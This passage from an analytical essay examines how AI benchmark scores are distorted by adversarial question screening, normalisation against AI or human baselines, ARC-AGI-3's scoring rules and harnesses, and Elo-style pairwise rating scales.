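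The jump from o1 to o3-mini is harder to judge because the questions were screened against o1 but not o3-mini. On the text questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini scored 5.6 points higher. Scores by subject help a little. o3-mini led o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in mathematics and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but it tied in computer science and trailed in chemistry and the humanities. An advantage that came only from the screen should have appeared in most subjects. The pattern looks more like a real gain in mathematical reasoning, although o3-mini could have been weaker than o1 in the other subjects, with the screen roughly offsetting the difference.

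Later scores weigh strongly against this worry. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) put the record at 48.4% on 12 February 2026, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 text questions, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those on the full set, but this can hardly explain a rise of more than 40 points since o1. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly early.

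So most of the rise in HLE scores since 2025 is probably real, but the benchmark hides the progress before it. GPT-4o and o1 score only 2.7% and 8.0%, and the organisers discarded the questions that could have shown how far apart they were. A chart that starts with these scores gives the impression that AI acquired expert-level academic knowledge almost from nothing in about a year.

### Screening also collects faulty questions

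A question with a wrong answer in its key looks hard, so it passes the screen. About 19 of every 100 HLE attempts passed. If 3 of those 100 had a wrong key and all 3 passed, faulty questions would make up 3 of the 19, or 16%, before any review.

Reviewers can remove some faulty questions, but HLE's reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later ran a programme for reporting errors and commissioned audits. After two rounds on samples of 300 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had claimed in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

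A disputed answer may still be correct, and Phan and colleagues report cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But if models got no credit on any of the disputed questions, the highest possible score would be about 85%, and a score of 55% would be about 65% of that maximum.

### HLE-Diamond and the CritPt hard subset

By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had replaced the original HLE in its Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its makers produced HLE-Diamond by "cleaning and refining" the original questions with input from research communities. That description gives no rule for which questions stayed and no information on whether any model's results influenced the choice.

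If the makers mainly removed questions with doubtful answers to create Diamond, scores would rise with no change in the models. A model at 55% could gain up to 10 points if the 15.4% estimate is right and it had been getting no credit on those questions. If they also dropped questions that recent models found easy, scores would fall, most of all for the models they consulted. A Diamond score alone doesn't show which effect was larger. Artificial Analysis warns that HLE and Diamond scores are not directly comparable, and Diamond also includes 272 image questions, which the company's earlier HLE runs left out. Because Diamond is a subset of HLE, its questions went through the same 2024 screen, so GPT-4o and o1 would probably still score very low on it.

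Artificial Analysis is more explicit about another test in the same index, CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Version 2 has 70 problems. The company made a hard subset of 40 by dropping the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts.

The CritPt rule is almost the reverse of HLE's. HLE's organisers removed an exact-answer question if even one model got it right, which pushed the whole panel's scores towards zero. CritPt removes only problems that all seven models solved every time, so each model loses the same 30 problems and the screen creates no false gap between them. It does multiply the existing gaps in their percentage scores by 70/40, or 1.75.

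The rule does hide earlier progress. An early model that solved none of the 70 problems would score 0% on the full set, and a later one that solved 28 of the 30 dropped problems and no others would score 40%. Both would score 0% on the hard subset. The rule can also make a weaker model look as good as a stronger one. If one of the seven models and a model outside that group each solve 20 of the 40 hard problems, they tie at 50% on the hard subset. On the full set, the first would score 71% because it solved all 30 dropped problems, while the second would score 50% if it solved only 15 of them.

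### The older argument over adversarial filtering

Researchers were screening questions well before HLE, at first to remove accidental clues. SNLI, a widely used language test, gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the second sentence alone. It got about two thirds of the answers right, compared with one third for guessing, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits that gave the answers away.

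Zellers and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such clues automatically in *HellaSwag*, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. A language model wrote the wrong endings. The researchers then repeatedly trained another model to spot them and replaced the endings it caught easily with ones that fooled it. People got over 95% of the finished questions right, while the best models at the time got under 48%. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

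AFLite applies the same idea with less computation. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, has them predict the answers to the rest, discards the questions they get right most often, and repeats. Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, found that filtering SNLI this way cut a strong model's score from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial NLI*, used human writers, as HLE later did. The writers tried to fool a particular model, and other people checked their answers. The team ran three rounds, using stronger models as they went.

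The argument for filtering is that removing questions a program can answer from a clue makes the score a better measure of the skill being tested. That argument is good when the filter is a simple classifier that can do little except exploit clues. It is much weaker for HLE, whose organisers discarded questions that capable models had answered correctly, whether by a shortcut or by knowing the subject.

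Phang and colleagues (2021) tested the fairness of the method in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite and ran it with 18 different screening models. Stronger screening models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models under test could change with the choice of screen. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, a problem similar to HLE's disputed answers. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to fool a particular model, including Adversarial NLI, the targeted model scored disproportionately low.

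Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued against choosing questions this way at all, because it guarantees poor scores for current models and obscures the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They seem right about absolute scores. Their argument is less persuasive for comparisons between later models, since on HLE the screening soon became irrelevant to which model was ahead.

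### Remedies

A test maker can screen questions with a model that won't appear on the chart. In the worked example, suppose the screen were a model E that can answer its own random half of the 400 questions on which models differ. E would fail 400 questions in all. A and B could each answer about 100 of those, so both would score 25%, and D would score 37.5%. But the strongest models make the best screens, and they are also the ones people most want to compare. As a compromise, a test maker could split the questions among several screening models and score each model only on the questions that others had screened. Successors to a screening model would still be penalized somewhat, as C was.

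Keeping a random sample of unscreened questions would preserve the lower part of the scale. If HLE's organisers had set aside 500 randomly chosen submissions, they could have estimated o1's score on the whole pool to within about four points. Many of these questions would be too easy to separate the models of 2026, but that doesn't matter if the screened set can separate them.

Reporting both sets is cheaper still, since a test maker who screens has already run the models on the questions that get dropped. Artificial Analysis does this for CritPt, running all 70 problems and listing the full set separately from the hard subset. For any model that still solves the 30 dropped problems, a score of *h* on the hard subset converts to

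full score = (30 + 40*h*) / 70,

so 50% on the hard subset is 71% on the full set.

Test makers can also leave room for higher scores without choosing questions that models failed. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, asks 544 everyday questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Both scores come from the same questions, so the stricter rule leaves room for improvement without hiding what models already get right. There is still an incentive to collect failures, though. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports a $50,000 contest for people who find tasks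 that frontier models still fail. If Google DeepMind adds the winning entries to the benchmark, it will need to keep them separate from the original questions, or later scores will fall for reasons unrelated to the models.

Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), called HLE-Rolling, so that researchers can switch to it once models approach the maximum score on the original. If they screen each batch of new questions against the best models of the day, those models will again score near zero. Publishing the rejected questions, along with every model's answers to them, would keep a record of what the models could already do.

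## What changes when scores are expressed relative to a first AI result or a human baseline?

A raw score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know whether people get 30% or 95% on the same test. Many charts therefore normalise the scores, usually between a weak result and a human one:

normalised score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

A model at the lower reference gets 0 and a model at the upper one gets 1, or 100%. This rescaling does no harm on a single test, but it can mislead people who compare or average several. One raw point becomes 100 / (upper − lower) normalised points, so the same raw change looks larger on a test whose two references are closer together.

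The reference scores also have to stay fixed. Min-max normalisation, in its simplest form, uses the worst and best scores in the current pool of models. Three models with raw scores of 40, 50 and 70 would get 0%, 33% and 100%. If a fourth model then scores 90, the first three now get 0%, 20% and 60%, although their raw scores are the same. The best model always gets 100%, so a chart of the best model's normalised score over time is flat however fast the models improve.

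A point in Frogger and a point in Pac-Man are different units, so researchers who train programs to play Atari video games needed fixed references. By convention, they set random play at 0% and a human player's score at 100% in each game, then average across games. Our World in Data's *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* plots such an average over 57 games.

Some game benchmarks don't subtract the score for random play. AI GameStore, a suite of games, divides a model's score by the median person's and sets the median at 100, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play games. Suppose pressing buttons at random earns 300 points and the median person gets 500. A model with 320 points scores 64 by the GameStore rule and 10% by the Atari rule. The second number describes the result better, since the model scored only slightly above random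 play.

### Charts that start from the first AI result

The best-known charts of AI against humans use the first AI result on each benchmark as the lower reference. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted popular benchmarks with initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0. Our World in Data, a research publisher, later drew a similar chart from Kiela's 2023 data, covering 1998 to 2023. Its page, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), sets the first result at −100 and human performance at 0, so

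chart score = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first AI score).

Suppose people score 80 on a test. The table shows what happens if the first model tested scored 20 or 70.

| Raw score | Chart score, first AI result 20 | Chart score, first AI result 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −100 | |
| 70 | −16.7 | −100 |
| 75 | −8.3 | −50 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | +16.7 | +100 |

A gain of 5 raw points moves the line by about 8 points in one column and by 50 in the other. Both columns could describe the same test, published in different years. If its makers publish it when models already score 70, the last 10 raw points before the human score account for the whole climb from −100 to 0. If they publish it when models score 20, those 10 points account for only a sixth of the climb. A steep line can therefore mean that models improved quickly or that the first model was already close to the human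 score, and a reader needs the raw scores to tell which.

The date at which a line crosses zero is more reliable, because a model reaches zero when its raw score equals the human score, whatever the first result was. Kiela and colleagues used their chart mainly to show that models once took decades to pass human scores and now take a few years on newer datasets. The crossing dates support this, but the time taken also depends on the first model's score. If the first models on newer datasets scored closer to humans, some of the apparent speed-up comes from having a smaller gap to close.

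Screening questions against current models has the opposite effect. The first results on Humanity's Last Exam were only a few per cent, so the gap to an expert's score covered nearly the whole scale. On a first-result chart, each raw point gained on that exam would move the line by only slightly more than one point.

Rescaling magnifies chance errors by the same factor as real gains. A model that scores 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 raw points. On the rescaled chart, that becomes about 3 points if the first AI result was 20%, and 20 points if it was 70%.

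### Averages depend on the reference

When people average normalised scores, the choice of reference can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 20 on one test and 80 on another, and model B scores 40 on both. Dividing each score by A's score on the same test gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 1.25. Dividing by B's scores instead gives A 1.25 and B 1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
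|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| B, raw score | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B divided by A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Whichever model is the reference, the other looks 25% better. Dividing by A's scores makes a raw point on test 1 count four times as much as one on test 2, because A scored 20 on test 1 and 80 on test 2. An average of ratios to an old model gives the most weight to the tests that model did worst on, so gains there look large, while equal gains on the tests it did well on look small.

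Fleming and Wallace addressed the same problem in computer speed benchmarks in 1986 and recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For B relative to A this is √(2.0 × 0.5) = 1, and for A relative to B it is also 1, so the two models tie whichever one is the reference. For any number of tests, the choice of reference doesn't change how two models compare, because the reference's scores cancel when one model's mean is divided by the other's.

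The geometric mean suits running times better than exam scores. A single score of 0 makes the mean 0, and the mean has no sensible value if a score is negative. Negative scores are common once a lower reference is subtracted. If test 1 had four options per question, blind guessing would earn 25 on average, and A's 20 would become −5. The geometric mean also treats a rise from 1% to 2% as equal to a rise from 40% to 80%. For A and B, a tie is arguably wrong. If each test has 100 tasks and every task is worth the same, A completes 100 of them and B only 80. Raw scores already have a common unit, the percentage of tasks solved, so it may be better not to normalise them.

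Atari scores have no common unit, so researchers had to normalise them and then find an average that a few games could not dominate. A program could reach 50% of human level on 56 games and 5,700% on one other, where the human tester scored only slightly more than random play. Its mean would be 149%, which looks superhuman, though the human beats it at 56 of the 57 games. Its median, the middle value when the games are ordered by score, would be 50%.

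However, the median ignores almost everything except the middle of the results. A program with a median of 50% could go from 0% to 49% on its 28 worst games without changing its median. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the results from all games and repeated runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. An extreme score on one game can't inflate it, and it varies less from run to run than the median. But if a program improves only on the quarter of games it plays worst, the interquartile mean won't show that either.

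### Which humans?

"Human level" can refer to an average person, an expert or the combined best of a group, and the choice changes the score as much as any formula does. Suppose guessing earns 25 on a science test, the average person gets 35 and experts get 75. A model with 65 is at 400% of human level if the reference is the average person, and at 80% if it is the expert. A further gain of 5 raw points adds 50 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. (Human experts can also anchor a rating based on wins and losses, and their working time can anchor a scale of task length.)

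These references can be far apart, as they are on the ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2025) collected attempts from over 1,700 people on the 800 public puzzles of the first version. People averaged about 76% on the 400 training puzzles and 64% on the 400 evaluation puzzles, but for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. A model that scored 70% on the evaluation puzzles would be above the average person but almost 30 points below the share of puzzles that at least one person solved.

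The average person scores 60% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. But the leaderboard lists humans at 100%, which means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task fully or partly solved it, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*. Its writer knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used for official scores.

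A group can easily reach 100% even if no member comes close. If ten people each solve a random 60% of the tasks, there is a 99.8% chance that at least two of them solve any given task. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which is far above the average person's score but still below "human level" as the leaderboard defines it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns human play into a score

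ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that makes the ARC-AGI tests, built the human reference into the score for the third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the goal by experiment. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the games, which the foundation keeps semi-private.

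The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, set out the scoring in three steps. Each level a model finishes earns

(human action count / model's action count)²,

and an unfinished level earns 0. The score for a game is an average over its levels, weighted by level number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. The final score is the mean over all the games.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-lowest action count among about ten testers. A model's score on each level was the baseline divided by the model's own action count, squared and capped at 100%. With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that took 10 would score 100%, one that took 12 would score 69%, one that took 20 would score 25%, and one that took 50 would score 4%. The foundation squared the ratio to penalize models that try everything until something works. To save money, it also stopped models once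 they had used five times the baseline number of actions, which it acknowledged might lower some scores.

ARC Prize (2026) claimed when announcing the benchmark that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. Squaring does not explain the size of that gap. If the cut-off and the score use the same human count, a finished level has a ratio of at least 1/5, so squaring can lower a score by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, the best launch score, 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, would still have been under 2%.

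The order of the launch models means very little, though. The first level of a six-level game counts for 1/21 of that game's score, or about 0.09% of the total across 55 games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, which a model would get by completing about three opening levels as efficiently as the human reference and no other levels. The designers deliberately made those opening levels easy, and random play sometimes solves them.

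### The April 2026 rescoring

ARC Prize changed two scoring rules on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The human count for each level became the median among people who had completed that level, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems with scoring against a human baseline. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best tester, whose result set the baseline, may have been lucky. And a player who easily beat the human action count on every level but one would still score below 100%, because beating it by a wider margin earned no extra credit.

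Switching the reference from the second-best tester to the median tester matters more than it seems, because the formula squares the reference action count. If the second-best tester took 20 actions and the median was 30, a model that took 40 goes from 25% to 56%. A median about 1.4 times the second-best count doubles a score. Opus 4.6's score doubled from 0.25% to 0.50%, and it moved from third to first among the launch models. ARC Prize described the overall effect as a marginal increase of half a percentage point, which is fair for a model scoring near 50% but misleading for one near zero.

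The higher cap lets fast levels make up for slow ones. If a model uses half the median number of actions on each of the first five levels of a six-level game and 1.25 times the median on the last, it would score 90% under a 100% cap. Under the 115% cap, its weighted average is just over 100%, which the scorer reduces to 100%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, so speed can't make up for an unfinished level.

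Applying the cap before or after squaring can also affect the score. The launch paper applied it before squaring, which made no difference while the cap was 1, but a cap of 1.15 applied that way would allow a level to earn 132%. The official scorer, as *VISTA* restates it, applies the cap after squaring.

### What the human 100% stands for

Humans "score 100%" on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of its testers finished. Humanity's Last Exam was screened in the opposite way. The ARC-AGI-3 rule is also fairly lenient. With ten testers, a game that only one person in ten can finish would pass about a quarter of the time.

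The foundation published counts of how many testers finished each of the 25 public games. All ten testers finished the game called r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Across all 25 games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The median excludes people who gave up on a level, so on the last levels of bp35 and sp80, which carry the most weight, the human reference is based on only two people each.

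OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its own model was scoring poorly at the time, but 48% is plausible given a completion rate of 42%. OpenAI's best result for that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 38.3% on the same games, which is 38% of the official human reference and 80% of the average tester's estimated score.

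The original gap was real, because models that scored under 1% were far below both the average tester and the official reference. But the choice of reference changes when models catch up.

### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games, using a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and sends the model's chosen action back to the game.

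The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and under it a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. According to OpenAI, this harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the oldest messages.

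ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

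The two headline scores are the best in each column but come from different effort settings. With effort held at the maximum, the gap is 36 points. More effort generally helped under the Standard harness, where the model had to work the game out again on every turn, but made almost no difference when the model could remember its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found a similar effect in July, when retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

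Some coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games under the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

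Which harness gives the right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games with it. This is a reasonable way to compare models, though it may penalise a model trained to rely on retained reasoning. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human testers, because they remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a score of 100% means matching them.

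The choice of human reference also matters here. The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and models, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, Astra's 62.7% already beats the average tester, and the two harnesses disagree about whether it has reached human level only because the official reference is higher than the average tester's score.

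Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels under the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score reflects almost none of that advantage, because a model gets 100% whether it takes 90% of the median number of actions on every level or only half. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objected that the metric prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance and comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches people.

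ARC Prize's own findings partly support the second complaint. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected models to finish games but waste many actions. A strong model's score therefore depends mostly on which levels it finished and little on how many actions it took.

By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Raw action counts could still separate these models, since a level can usually be solved in well under the human median number of actions. Reporting the average number of actions relative to that median, with no cap, alongside the share of levels finished would show whether later models keep improving.

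## What happens when models are rated by comparison with other models?

A judge, either a person or another AI model, sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. Researchers turn the results of thousands of these matches into a rating for each model. The ratings have no maximum, because a stronger model can always win more often, so they largely avoid saturation. However, they have no natural zero, and the gap between two models' ratings depends on the judges and the tasks as well as on the models.

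### From wins to ratings

The usual method comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each model a positive number called its strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

chance that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

and the odds of A winning are *a* to *b*. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 1, 2 and 6. B beats A at odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B at 3 to 1, so C should beat A at 6 to 1. The method assumes that odds multiply in this way for any three models, and real matches can show whether they do.

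Strengths can run into the thousands, so most leaderboards convert them to Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who designed the system for chess:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + *K*.

*K* can be any number. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings*, a guide to the conversion, calls it an arbitrary constant. With *K* at 1000, the three models get 1000, 1120 and 1311. Subtracting one rating from another cancels *K*, and a lead of *d* points gives

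chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and 200 points means 76%. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. Elo ratings are therefore log-odds in different units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 points. (Item response theory uses nearly the same formula, with test questions in place of opponents.)

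Researchers estimate the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable. If A has won 75 of 100 matches against B, the best estimate is that A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, which is a lead of 191 points. If A has won all 100, the estimated lead is infinite, so the software usually adds a small penalty for extreme values.

### Why somebody has to choose the zero

Multiplying every model's strength by 10 adds 400 points to every rating but leaves all the odds unchanged. Match results therefore cannot distinguish ratings of 1000, 1120 and 1311 from ratings of 1400, 1520 and 1711, however many matches are played. The publisher has to fix either one model's rating or the average of all the ratings. Changing that choice later is harmless, provided that every rating moves by the same amount.

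*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that strengths have a true zero. A model with zero strength would lose to everyone, and doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against any opponent. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale, but only for the odds of winning. Elo ratings measure the same odds on an interval scale.

### Win rates against one reference model

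It costs less to match every model against the same opponent and publish the percentage of matches each one wins. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by the research group LMSYS, lists one such test for the group's Vicuna model in its table of evaluation methods. In that test, GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers.

Using a win rate imposes a ceiling again, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. The next table starts with a model rated equal to the reference and adds 200 Elo points at each step.

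| Lead over the reference | Win rate | Gain in win rate | Losses in 800 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 400 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 26.0 points | 192 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 14.9 points | 73 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 6.0 points | 25 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 2.1 points | 8 |
| 1000 | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 3 |

If each model in a series beats the one before it 76% of the time, the last two can still have almost the same win rate against a much earlier model. Comparing them directly would show the difference within a few dozen comparisons.

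AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare models' answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The first version's reference was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The leading models were soon winning well over 90% of their matches against it, which left little room for scores to rise. The second version used the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, and every model's score fell.

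If odds multiply, an old win rate can be converted to the new reference. Suppose a model wins 90% of its matches against the old reference, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the new reference wins 95%, or 19 to 1. The model's odds against the new reference are then 9 to 19, so its win rate drops from 90% to 32% even though the model hasn't changed. But the conversion is unreliable when win rates are close to 100%. If the new reference's true win rate against the old one were 97%, the model's converted win rate would be 22%, and a few dozen lucky matches could account for the difference. It is safer to run the old models again against the new reference.

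### How Arena sets its scale

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, is the best-known ranking of this kind. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor to the website types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning which models they were. The site collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

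At first, Arena updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. All models started at 1000. In the site's early code, the winner of a match between equals gained 2 points and the loser lost 2. A 400-point favourite gained only 0.36 points for winning and lost 3.64 for losing. The final ratings depended on the order of the votes, because recent results counted for more. That suits chess players, whose ability changes over time, but not a fixed version of an AI model. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which it said made the ratings "significantly more stable". It also began to rate different versions of GPT-4 separately, since a developer can change a model without changing its name.

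Arena now multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which it calls "a purely cosmetic transformation" that brings them into the range of chess ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, mentions no anchor model. The coefficients' zero point seems to come instead from the penalty for extreme values that Arena includes in the fit. Adding the same amount to every coefficient doesn't change the predicted results, so the fit uses the amount that makes the penalty smallest. If the penalty is on the squares of the coefficients, one of the two common choices that Arena mentions, their average is zero and the average rating is 1000.

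When ratings are anchored to the average of all the models, adding a model shifts the scale. Suppose four models are rated 850, 950, 1050 and 1150, so the average is 1000, and a fifth is added that is 250 points better than the best of them. It would be rated 1400 on the old scale, but that would raise the average to 1080, so every rating drops by 80 to bring the average back to 1000. The old leader falls from 1150 to 1070, and the new model enters at 1320. Comparing the top ratings on the two leaderboards would suggest that the frontier had risen by 170 points, when it had risen by 250. A chart drawn from the latest leaderboard alone would show the full gap, since all five ratings come from the same fit.

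In a pool of 150 models, one newcomer rated 400 points above the average lowers the others' ratings by less than 3 points. Dozens of strong models join each year, though, and their effects add up. The effect would be larger if Arena also dropped old models from the calculation, but it keeps matches between retired and current models because they still provide information about the current ones.

Arena has also changed the data behind its ratings. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to pairings that occur often. Because odds don't multiply exactly, this can move the ratings as well as alter their random error. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into matches partway through. These chats contain longer and harder requests and more coding. Voters in these matches favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same developer as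 the one they had been talking to. Arena estimates both biases when it fits the ratings and removes them. It warned that scores might shift slightly while it added older votes of this kind.

### Three scales for GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead of the public. For GDPval-AA, it uses 220 tasks from GDPval, which OpenAI drew from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Models have to produce finished files, such as documents or spreadsheets. A judge compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which, and a tie counts as half a win for each.

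Artificial Analysis has set the GDPval-AA scale in at least three ways since January 2026. On the original scale, it rated GPT-5.4 highest in March 2026, at 1667. The second version followed on 15 June, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and fixed the work of human experts at 1000. It also replaced the single judge with a panel of three and raised the limit on a model's working steps from 100 to 250. Version 2.1, released in September, instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run at its maximum reasoning setting, at 1600. On that scale, Artificial Analysis rates Claude Opus 5.5 highest, at 1866.

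The top rating rose by 199 points between the first scale and the third, but the two ratings are on different scales, so the rise doesn't measure the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5. With a 199-point lead on a single scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat GPT-5.4 in 76% of matches. The true gap could be twice or half as large. The company also doesn't explain in its version history how the original scale was set.

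Any three models that appear on both scales would show what had happened. In March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 34 points behind GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 27 points behind that. If the gaps were still 34 and 27 on the new scale, the company would only have moved the zero, and one subtraction would convert every old rating. If they were 50 and 40, it would have stretched the scale as well, and if the order had changed, no conversion would work. (Small differences could be chance, since each rating has a margin of error.)

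Moving the anchor from human experts to DeepSeek does no damage by itself, but the ratings lose their most useful meaning. On the June scale, judges preferred the work of a model rated above 1000 to an expert's more often than not. On the September scale, a rating of 1600 means only that a model is level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Experts may still be near 1000, but the scale no longer fixes them there.

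Anchoring to a current model makes good statistical sense because a match gives the most information when either side could win. If experts are still near 1000, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat them 99.3% of the time, and a match against an expert would give about a twentieth as much information as a match against DeepSeek. After a first round with varied opponents, Artificial Analysis arranges most matches between models with similar ratings. This saves money, but the gap between the best and weakest models is then estimated through a chain of small gaps. An error in the assumption that odds multiply could build up along the chain, and there would be few direct matches to reveal it.

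### Changes that alter the gaps

Version 2.1 brought another change, which did more than move the zero. Artificial Analysis now fits the ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who make mistakes. In its standard form, Crowd-BT supposes that a judge reports the true winner with some probability *q* and the loser otherwise:

recorded win rate = *q* × (true win rate) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − true win rate).

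Suppose model A is 400 points better than model B, so that it truly wins 90.9% of the time, and judges are right 90% of the time. The recorded win rate is then 82.7%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats this as the true win rate and puts A only 272 points ahead. Crowd-BT corrects for the judges' mistakes and recovers the 400-point gap. If judges were right 80% of the time, the ordinary fit would put A 187 points ahead.

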